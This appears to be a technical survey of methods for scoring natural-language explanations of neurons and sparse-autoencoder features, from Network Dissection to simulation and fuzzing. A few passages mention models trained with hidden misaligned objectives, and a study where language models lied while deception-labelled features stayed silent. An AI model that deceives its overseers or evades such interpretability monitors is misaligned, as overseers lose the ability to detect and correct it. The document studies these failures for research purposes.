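# Evaluating natural-language explanations of neurons in large language models

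## Neurons, explanations and the scores first used for image classifiers

Evaluating an explanation of a neuron means measuring how well a short text describes when one small part of a neural network becomes active. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one scalar output inside the network, and its value on a given input is its activation. An explanation is a phrase, such as "names of pets", proposed to describe the inputs that make the activation high. Researchers first scored such phrases on image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories, and many methods now used for language models descend from that work.

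### Neurons in pictures and in text

A convolutional network, long the standard kind of image classifier, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces one number at every position, and researchers treat the filter as a single neuron. Its activations on one picture form a grid, called the activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and has 512 such neurons in its last convolutional layer. They found that one of these neurons responded to airplanes, although the training data contained no airplane labels.

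A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, or feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens, and in GPT-type models a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values (typically four times as long), passes each value through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of these hidden values.

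A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a way of tracing computations through such models, writes the activation of neuron $u$ in layer $l$ at token $t$ of text $x$ as $m_u^{(l,t)}(x)$. The MLP receives only that token's vector, but attention has already added information from earlier tokens to it. The activation can therefore depend on a sentence several pages back, but never on later text.

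Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as active when its value is above zero, but the value can also be negative, and the text that makes it negative may be quite different from the text that makes it positive. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) therefore gives each MLP neuron two descriptions, one for each sign.

Many neurons can't be described by a single phrase. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Their visualisations are evidence against a subtle property common to all three. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons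 polysemantic. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Superposition is therefore probably not the only cause.

Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active values. It approximates the layer's activation vector $x$ as

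$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so that only a few features are active at once. From a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. People write and score explanations of SAE features in much the same way as explanations of neurons, and "unit" covers both here. The two behave differently enough, though, that a result on features is weak evidence about raw neurons.

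### Why explain units, and what a wrong explanation costs

Researchers hope that a readable list of what a model's parts respond to would let people inspect the model itself as well as its answers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) names safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as uses. Some of this already happens, mostly with SAE features. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it, with SAEs among the techniques. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes comparing a model before and after a harmful round of training and picking out the features whose activations changed most. Those features are of little use until someone can explain what they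 respond to.

Nobody can write these explanations by hand at the scale required. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. Explanations produced this way tend to read well whether or not they are right. Huang and colleagues warn that an appealing but incorrect explanation passes its error on to every application built on it. For example, someone who tries to edit what a model does with dates by changing a neuron wrongly labelled "years" will find that the model behaves as before.

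*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a case closer to safety work. Language models played a game in which they lied, and the study checked whether SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were active. Most of these features stayed inactive through most of the lying. The labels may have been fair descriptions of text *about* deception, but anyone relying on these features to detect a model's own deception would have been falsely reassured.

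### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for scoring with a method for convolutional image networks. The method treats each neuron as a crude program for outlining one kind of thing in a picture, and scores the outline.

Network Dissection starts from labelled images. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into a dataset named Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts of objects and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and software added a colour name to every pixel. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

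The procedure for one neuron then runs as follows.

1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation map on each.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask, since the map is much coarser than the picture, and mark every position at or above the threshold as active.
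4. For each concept, compare the active region with the region people labelled.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels both active and labelled}}{\text{pixels active, labelled or both}}$$

with both counts summed over the dataset. (The sums leave out images that have no label of the concept's category, such as colour or material.) If a neuron marks 40 pixels, the labelled region has 50 and they share 30, the union is 60 and the IoU is 0.5. A perfect outline scores 1. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues count it as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04.

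That looks like a very low bar, but real scores are low as well. The units that Bau and colleagues feature from one network on the project page score between roughly 0.09 and 0.29. Scores are low partly because the threshold fixes the active share of all positions at 0.5%. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even an ideal neuron, active only on that concept, could reach only about 0.1. The score works well for ranking concepts against each other but is a poor absolute grade.

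The airplane neuron also shows that a neuron can detect an object fairly well but outline it poorly. In their 2020 update of the method, Bau and colleagues raised the active share to 1% and took labels for 1,825 concepts from a segmentation model, a network trained to outline objects. The neuron's IoU for "airplane" was 0.09, but a cut-off on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a separate set of images, where guessing would give 50%.

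Another experiment bears on whether single neurons are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that network, at least, individual neurons were a better place to look for concepts than arbitrary mixtures of them.

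The obvious weakness is the limited list of concepts. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that matches an understandable concept scores badly if Broden has no label for it.

### Showing people the most activating images

A simpler method, which needs no pixel labels, is to show people the images on which a neuron is most active and ask whether the explanation fits. Bau and colleagues used it to check their own labels from Network Dissection. They showed raters 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among the neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, where neurons respond to edges and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%.

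This practice measures recall, the share of active inputs to which the explanation applies. (Some papers call this precision.) It uses no inputs on which the neuron is inactive, so "animal" scores as high as "pet" for a neuron that is active only on pets.

Explaining a neuron from its top examples also works poorly for text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on BERT, an earlier language model that reads a sentence in both directions. Their neurons were single coordinates of the model's final output for a sentence, not hidden MLP values. For one neuron, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora were all about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels followed a third pattern. Across four datasets, the neurons they annotated had an average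 of 2.5 distinct patterns each, so an explanation based on one dataset could seem convincing and still fail on the others.

Random directions in BERT also looked as meaningful as neurons. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), and noticing a pattern is a looser standard than an IoU score. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the rotation experiment on images, and it suggests that a striking set of top examples is much weaker evidence in text than in images.

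### One notation for all the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, noticed that these procedures, and nearly all later ones, have the same form. The activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation on each of the test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The concept-label vector $c$ lists whether the explanation applies to each input, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a value in between, such as the fraction of raters who said yes. The score is a function of the two vectors, $s(a, c)$.

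Their example is a neuron active only on pets, tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. After a threshold has turned high activations into 1 and the rest into 0, the vectors are:

- activation: $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$
- labels for "pet": $c = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$
- labels for "dog": $c = (1,0,1,0,0,0)$
- labels for "animal": $c = (1,1,1,1,1,1)$

IoU works the same way with inputs in place of pixels. It is the number of positions where both vectors have a 1, divided by the number where at least one does. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

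An evaluation written this way is defined by four choices: the formula $s$, the source of the labels in $c$, the granularity (whether one entry stands for a pixel, a token or a whole input), and the test data. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the test inputs must differ from those used to write the explanation, or the score will reward overfitting. Four evaluations make these choices as follows.

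| Evaluation | Formula | Source of labels | Granularity | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues) | IoU | human annotation | pixel | Broden |
| Rating of top images (Bau and colleagues) | roughly recall | human raters | whole image | most activating images |
| Bills and colleagues | correlation | activations predicted by GPT-4 | token | most activating and random texts |
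| Huang and colleagues | F1, which combines precision and recall | GPT-3.5 | whole input | sentences written to fit the explanation, and corpus sentences that activate the neuron |

The scheme is useful because a critic can object to one slot and leave the others alone. It assumes that each input receives its own label, so it does not cover the common practice of having raters judge a group of pictures together. Oikarinen and colleagues regard group judgments as a less precise way of asking the same question, which seems fair for pictures.

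### What pictures make easy

In an image, a concept has a visible location. An annotator can outline an airplane, and the overlap between that outline and a neuron's activation map is meaningful. Each activation of a convolutional neuron depends on the area around one point in the image, but in a language model it can depend on all of the text so far. Bills and colleagues report a "pattern break" neuron and other context-sensitive neurons, and a token can break a pattern only in relation to the tokens before it. A label based only on the active token will miss what such a neuron responds to, and the activations don't show which earlier words mattered.

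Network Dissection also needs labelled data, and *CoSy* (2024), a later method for scoring explanations of image neurons, notes that Network Dissection is limited to datasets with pixel-level masks. For text, the human-labelled collections that Feldhus and Kopf list include beer and hotel reviews. These are useful for controlled experiments but cover far too little of what a language model might represent. Vision researchers had a milder form of this problem. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) object that a fixed list of concepts limits explanations to what the user already expects. Much of the field has since moved to free-text descriptions. When an explanation can be any sentence, there are no existing labels for it, so a person or a model has to read it and produce them, and their mistakes affect the score.

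Evaluations of image classifiers also tend to judge each input as a whole. A rater looks at a photograph and answers yes or no, and vision methods without pixel labels often reduce the activation map to one number per image, as *LINE* (2026) does. Treating text this way is also common. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron as a function from a text to a single number, and Huang and colleagues take the highest activation over the tokens of a phrase. This is harmless for a phrase, but a long article probably mentions a pet, a date and a city somewhere, so almost any explanation applies to some part of it and almost any neuron is active at some point in it. Cutting the text down to a few words around the active token makes it clearer whether the explanation applies, but may remove the passage that made the neuron active.

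## Choosing the claim, the unit of text and the test texts

Before scoring an explanation, a researcher has to decide what would count as evidence against it, and a short phrase usually doesn't specify this. *NeuronScope* gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. An automatic explainer reported that neuron 12085 in layer 5 was active on the names Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. All eight are American towns with a university. Suppose a researcher describes this neuron as "a neuron for college towns".

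### Four readings of one phrase

Readers could take the phrase in at least four ways, and different evidence counts against each.

| Reading | Evidence against it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| College towns make the neuron active, perhaps among other things | College towns on which it stays inactive | Precision |
| The neuron is active only on college towns | Other texts on which it is active | Recall |
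| The neuron is active on college towns and on nothing else | Either of these | Precision and recall together |
| When active, the neuron makes the model more likely to mention college towns | A change in the activation that has no such effect | Change in the output |

In the earlier example of a neuron active only on pets, the explanation "dog" has perfect precision and "animal" has perfect recall, so only a score that combines precision and recall ranks "pet" above both.

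Oikarinen and colleagues use two functions to distinguish a neuron's inputs from its effects. An explanation of the inputs approximates $x \to a(x)$, which maps a text to the neuron's activation. An explanation of the effects approximates $z \to g(z, r(x))$, where $z$ is the value an experimenter gives the neuron, $r(x)$ contains the activations of the other neurons in the layer, and $g$ is the rest of the network. They think an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly in two separate descriptions.

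A neuron's inputs and its effect can easily call for different descriptions. A neuron active on "Corvallis" might make "Oregon" more likely as the next word, in which case "college towns" describes its inputs and "US states" describes its effect. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) study models in which each MLP neuron has two input weight vectors and one output weight vector, and they analyse the input and output weights separately. They also describe positive and negative activations separately, because one input vector controls whether the neuron is active and the other sets the sign of the activation.

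A claim about a unit should specify an activation cut-off as well as a sign. Feldhus and Kopf raise the possibility that a unit represents different concepts at different activation strengths. If so, an explanation of its strongest activations would be wrong about the weaker ones.

Some tests support only weaker claims than those in the table. Avrahamy and colleagues split each neuron's weights into many directions, chosen so that each one points strongly to a few words of the model's vocabulary, and described every direction in a short text. A language model then wrote 40 passages that fitted each description and 40 that did not. A description passed if the neuron's average peak activation was reliably higher on the passages that fitted. Average pass rates ranged from 46% to 71% across the layers they tested, against 17% to 25% for a random baseline. A pass shows that the concept tends to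 raise the activation, but not that the neuron is active on most passages that fit or inactive on most others.

### Tokens, passages and documents

In Network Dissection, an activation in the wrong part of the image lowers the score. When each image has a single label, a neuron active anywhere in an image of a dog counts as agreeing with "dog". The corresponding choice for text is whether to label tokens or passages.

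Token labels are strict, and sometimes they lower an explanation's score only because of a labelling convention. Suppose a model splits "Corvallis" into three tokens and the neuron is active only on the last. This is reasonable, because the model processes text from left to right and the name isn't complete until then. If an annotator labels all three tokens as "college town", the IoU is only 1/3. If the annotator labels the passage instead, the IoU is 1, although the explanation is no better.

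Passage labels don't record where in the passage a neuron is active, so a neuron active on the comma after the town's name, or on an unrelated word three sentences later, would also get an IoU of 1. Long passages make this worse. If a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, scattered independently, it will be active somewhere in 99.4% of 512-token passages, and passage labels will hardly distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. For a neuron active on 0.01% of tokens, the figure is about 5%, which is low enough for a meaningful comparison. Labelling whole documents raises both figures further and suits only claims about the document, such as its language or genre.

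Token labels are also harder to assign than pixel labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) note that an image patch showing a dog's ear has a few closely related interpretations, such as its shape, its texture or simply "ear". They contrast this with the token "Socrates" in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. That token is a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise, a step in a familiar pattern of reasoning and a word with a capital letter. They are writing about attribution (working out which parts of an input or a model produced an answer), but anyone labelling tokens faces the same difficulty. Whether "step in a syllogism" applies to "Socrates" depends on the surrounding sentence, so the labeller must see that sentence even when the label belongs to one token. Deciding how far back the labeller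 needs to look is harder.

When the claim concerns a word or phrase, a sensible default is to label tokens and count an activation on the last token of the phrase as a match. Passage labels suit claims about a topic or style, because no single token expresses the concept.

### Pooling activations over a passage

A neuron has one activation per token, so scoring whole passages requires combining these into one value per passage, which is called pooling. The two usual methods, taking the maximum and taking the mean, can give completely different results.

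In a 512-token passage, a "spiky" neuron might have an activation of 5 on one token and 0 on the rest, so its maximum is 5 and its mean is 5/512, or about 0.01. A "steady" neuron might have an activation of 0.1 on every token, so its maximum and mean are both 0.1. The spiky neuron is fifty times as active as the steady one when measured by maximum activation, but only about a tenth as active when measured by mean activation.

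The same reversal can happen between two passages for a single neuron. This affects the score directly, because the pooled values determine which passages count as active. For the same neuron and texts, an explanation such as "college towns" could look right under the maximum and wrong under the mean.

Passage length also affects both methods. In a sentence of 16 tokens, a single activation of 5 gives a mean of 0.31, and the spiky neuron scores higher by both methods. The longer the passage, the less a brief activation raises the mean. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer passage is more likely to contain a stray high value. Negative activations can also distort the mean, because a 3 and a −3 cancel out and make an active neuron look inactive.

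Published work uses both the maximum and the mean. Avrahamy and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, while Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, select 512-token excerpts by their mean activation. The maximum suits a claim that something occurs in the passage, such as the name of a town, while the mean suits a property that holds throughout, such as being in French. An evaluator who uses one pooling method for every neuron will misjudge some of them, so it is safest to avoid pooling wherever token labels are practical.

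### Which texts to test on

The claim also determines which texts an evaluator needs. Measuring recall requires only texts on which the neuron is active, whereas measuring precision requires texts to which the explanation applies, including those that leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues note that cost is a main reason human studies have usually measured only recall. Most texts in a random sample don't contain the concept, so labelling the whole sample is expensive and tends to give noisy results.

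Random samples may also contain too few activations. Zhang and Wang imagine an SAE feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test texts may well include neither, leaving the explanation untested. If tokens are treated as independent, a sample of 10,000 contains one active token on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Finding a hundred active tokens takes about a million tokens of text. Avrahamy and colleagues recorded activations on 2 million tokens, enough for about 200 active tokens from a unit this rare. *NeuronScope* avoids the problem by studying the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so its results are a poor guide to rarely active ones.

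Test texts are easy to keep apart from those used to write the explanation when the explainer makes a single attempt, but harder when scores guide the writing. In *NeuronScope*, a language model rewrites each explanation for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions a round, and the version that scores best on held-out texts is kept. With as many as forty versions compared this way, the held-out texts help to shape the explanation. *NeuronScope* describes no further set of texts for the final score. Some of the reported gain from rewriting, about 0.05 to 0.10 in correlation, may therefore come from picking versions that happened to score well on those texts. A third set of texts, used only once at the end, would show how much of the gain remains on new texts.

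### Why one corpus is not enough

The best-known warning against relying on one corpus comes from a BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The same neuron seemed to be about songs in one dataset and dated historical events in another. Someone who had only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the explanation it suggested.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to the datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. BERT tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Another dataset occupies a different part of the space, so different sentences lie furthest along the same direction. The clustering of similar sentences would also explain why random directions looked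 as meaningful as neurons did. Annotators probably add a little to the illusion, since they sometimes reported a pattern even among randomly drawn sentences.

The experiment used one value per sentence, so it involved no pooling over tokens, and its result applies to hidden MLP neurons in GPT-type models only by analogy.

Oikarinen and colleagues agree that the choice of corpus matters, but they also blame the decision to look only at the top sentences, which measures only recall. If someone had labelled a broad sample of the Quora questions for "meaning of songs", they might have found many such questions with low activations and rejected the explanation without testing it on Wikipedia. This criticism is fair, but a second corpus is still necessary because an explanation could hold for every question on Quora, at every level of activation, and be wrong about encyclopedia articles.

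A comparison by Avrahamy and colleagues suggests that both problems are real in current models. They took 150 random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and had a language model judge which of two descriptions better explained an activation. One description combined the directions they had found in the neuron's weights. The other was based on the neuron's 20 most activating texts and the vocabulary words its weights pointed to most strongly. The two were nearly tied on the 100 most activating test texts from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. The direction-based description did best on Pile texts ranked 100 to 500 and on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. An evaluation that used only the top Pile texts would have missed most of that advantage. However, all the test texts activated the neuron, so a description could also have won by being too broad.

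Projects still test on different corpora. Feldhus and Kopf list three that explained neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One used chatbot conversations and web pages, another used the Pile, and the third used C4, a cleaned copy of a web crawl. Any difference between their scores may come partly from the texts. The corpus can also hide part of what a neuron does. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found to be active on Korean, among other things, would not show this activity in an English-only corpus, so an explanation that left out Korean would not score lower for the omission.

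An average score can hide a complete failure on one corpus, so it makes sense to report a separate score for each. If only one corpus is available, the explanation should name it, as in "on English web pages, active on college towns".

### Explanations with several parts

When a neuron is active on several unrelated things, an explanation that names only one of them has low recall, even if it is accurate. *NeuronScope* tries to solve this by listing several conditions. A language model drafts broad explanations from the most activating texts and splits them into single conditions. Software then groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most typical one from each group for rewriting. For the neurons studied, the final explanations averaged about five parts in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

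Each part of a list has its own score, and there are several ways to combine the parts into a score for the whole list. Suppose a neuron is active on ten test texts, of which six mention college towns and four contain Python comments. "College towns" applies to exactly those six, so its IoU is 0.6. "Python comments" applies to exactly the other four, so its IoU is 0.4. A mistaken part, "contracts", applies to ten texts on which the neuron is inactive, so its IoU is 0. The union method treats the list as one explanation that applies wherever at least one part does.

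| Explanation | Best part | Average of parts | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| College towns | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| College towns; Python comments | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| College towns; Python comments; contracts | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Taking the best part gives all three explanations the same score, so it doesn't reward the writer for completing the list or penalize them for adding incorrect parts. The average is worse in one respect, because it falls when the writer adds a correct part. Only the union gives the complete and correct list the highest score. It sets the label of text $i$ to $c_i = \max_k c_{k,i}$, where $c_{k,i}$ is the label of part $k$ on that text, and then applies the usual formula once.

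Scoring the best part of an explanation instead of averaging its parts can affect the result more than the quality of the explanation does. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Kopf and colleagues report that explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.85 for the best of five parts and 0.65 for the average. The best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons also scored 0.65.

*NeuronScope* follows none of these methods exactly. It defines each part's target as that part's group of strongly activating texts, and uses the correlation between predicted and actual activations as its score. The neuron-level scores range from 0.39 to 0.66 after rewriting, but the paper does not explain how it combines the parts' scores to get them. Scoring a part only on its own group also leaves out the texts most likely to expose a mistake.

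*NeuronScope* explains neuron 12085 in three parts: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns or cities in the world. Each part contains the one before it, so their union is the same as the third part. If the neuron responds to American college towns, the union would score poorly on a varied set of texts, because it would wrongly predict activation on Paris and Nairobi. But on a handful of texts about Rolla and Corvallis, all three parts could score well.

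If the test texts are all active ones, adding a part can raise the union's score but never lower it, so the score favors longer lists. It is better to measure precision for each part separately, which catches wrong parts such as "contracts", and recall for the union, which catches omissions.

Avrahamy and colleagues come close to this by testing separately whether each description raises the activation and whether the set of descriptions covers the neuron's behaviour. For the coverage test, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 most activating texts for each neuron and used the neuron's weights to find the direction that best matched each text. A language model then had to pick the description of that direction from among five, four of which came from other neurons. It chose correctly in 49% to 60% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They did not run this test for effects on the output.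 An active neuron promotes all of its output concepts at once, so a particular activation cannot clearly be assigned to any one of them.

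## Scoring by predicting activations: simulation, detection and fuzzing

In most evaluations of explanations for language model units, a second language model, the scorer, reads the explanation and predicts where the unit is active in the test texts. The explanation's score depends on how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced this approach at OpenAI in May 2023 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to score them. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation.

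GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received the explanation and a new text without the activations, and at every token it gave a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for 0, 0.2 for 5 and 0.1 for 10 give a prediction of 2. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations over the tokens of all the test texts together:

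$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $a_{st}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and the bars denote means over all tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron has activations of (0, 0, 0, 8, 0) on "She moved to Auburn yesterday", with each word counted as one token. A simulator given the explanation "college towns" might predict (0, 0, 0, 9, 0). The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 1 even though 9 is too high, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. A simulator given "places and dates" might predict (0, 0, 0, 8, 8), which lowers the correlation to 0.61.

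Bills and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. One used five random excerpts, and the other, as Zhang and Wang describe, used five random excerpts plus the five that most activated the neuron. The mixture guarantees some active tokens to predict, but it weights the score towards the neuron's strongest activations.

Most explanations scored badly. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 (0.33%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports an average score of about 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found an average of 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions on a sample of 400 of these neurons. Bills and colleagues thought most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Huang and colleagues used a different test and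 found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs scored poorly too, so poorly written explanations can't be the only problem. Another experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that part of the problem lies in the neurons themselves. They started with random directions in layer 10 (a direction is a weighted mixture of neurons) and alternated between explaining each direction and adjusting it so that its activations correlated better with the simulator's predictions. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The 0.718 is inflated because the procedure optimizes the same score used to evaluate it. Still, the result indicates that GPT-4 could describe some directions in the layer but few of its single neurons.

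Bills and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons may have no short description, and that an explanation that fits the test texts may fail on a different kind of text because it only describes a correlation. They also noted that the method describes what activates a neuron but not the neuron's effects. A neuron active on full stops, for example, might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. A bug affects the released data. According to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, OpenAI ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly wrong activation function. The resulting errors were small, with a median of 0.009 in GPT-2 Small.

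Researchers have since replaced nearly every part of this procedure. They now mostly explain SAE features, and they usually show the explainer ordinary text with the active tokens marked. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) found that the older format, a list of tokens and their activations, led to lower-scoring explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) draws the explainer's examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top. But OpenAI's token-and-activation format is still sometimes used, as in an explanation by GPT-4o-mini on a 2026 page of Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their explanations.

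The choice of examples changes what the explainer writes, and either the top examples or a wider sample can produce the worse explanation. For one SAE feature, Paulo and colleagues got an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, from the top examples. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on one test rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the top examples produced a clear explanation about food and leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored close to chance.

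### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires predicting an activation for every token, which is slow and expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed treating the explanation as a classifier that separates passages that activate the feature from those that don't, and Paulo and colleagues developed the idea into a standard set of tests. They argue that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so knowing where it is non-zero captures most of its behaviour. This argument is weaker for raw neurons, many of which are somewhat active on most tokens.

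In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages in random order, and answers 1 for each passage that contains what the explanation describes and 0 for each that doesn't. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer should answer 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 200 passages of 32 tokens. The feature is active in 100 passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and inactive in the other 100. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

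The worked examples in the prompt affect how strictly the scorer judges. In one, the explanation is about words for positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position", but the sample answer for fuzzing accepts a passage in which "running backs" and the word "end" in "Defensive end" are marked. A scorer that follows this example will be lenient towards an explanation that names the wrong member of the right category.

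Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

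The cheaper form of simulation gets the predictions for a whole text in one pass. It requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Researchers who use such a model have to pay for the token-by-token version, which costs around thirty times as much as fuzzing.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, one feature was explained as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further information, often in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature was active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because", and the scorer could recognize the word as a linking verb once it was marked. Without the marks, the explanation gave the scorer little help, since linking verbs occur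 in a large share of English sentences. An explanation can therefore score well on fuzzing by naming the right kind of word while giving almost no information about when that word activates the feature.

Across 800 explanations of SAE features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. An explanation can still score much lower on simulation than on fuzzing. One about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.19 on simulation and 0.97 on fuzzing. A simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text.

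That example also shows that fuzzing scores depend on where the wrong marks are placed. EleutherAI's first version put them on inactive tokens inside active passages, so scorers had to pick out the right token, and they did very badly. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, as Chen describes them, the wrong marks are in passages where the feature is inactive throughout, so a scorer can often answer from the topic alone. The number and position of the marks can also reveal the answer. Both versions are called fuzzing, but their results aren't comparable.

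Paulo and colleagues tried two other scores that use the same active and inactive passages. Embedding scoring uses a small text-matching model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage, and costs about $50 for 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring tests whether the explanation makes the passage easier for a language model to predict. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.28 for embedding scoring and 0.15 for surprisal scoring. Embedding scoring looks useful for quickly discarding very poor explanations, but it misses grammatical patterns. For example, one feature was active on "plus", and its explanation was about logical connectives. Simulation scored this explanation at 0.73, but embedding scoring gave it 0.43, which is below chance.

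### Random text is too easy

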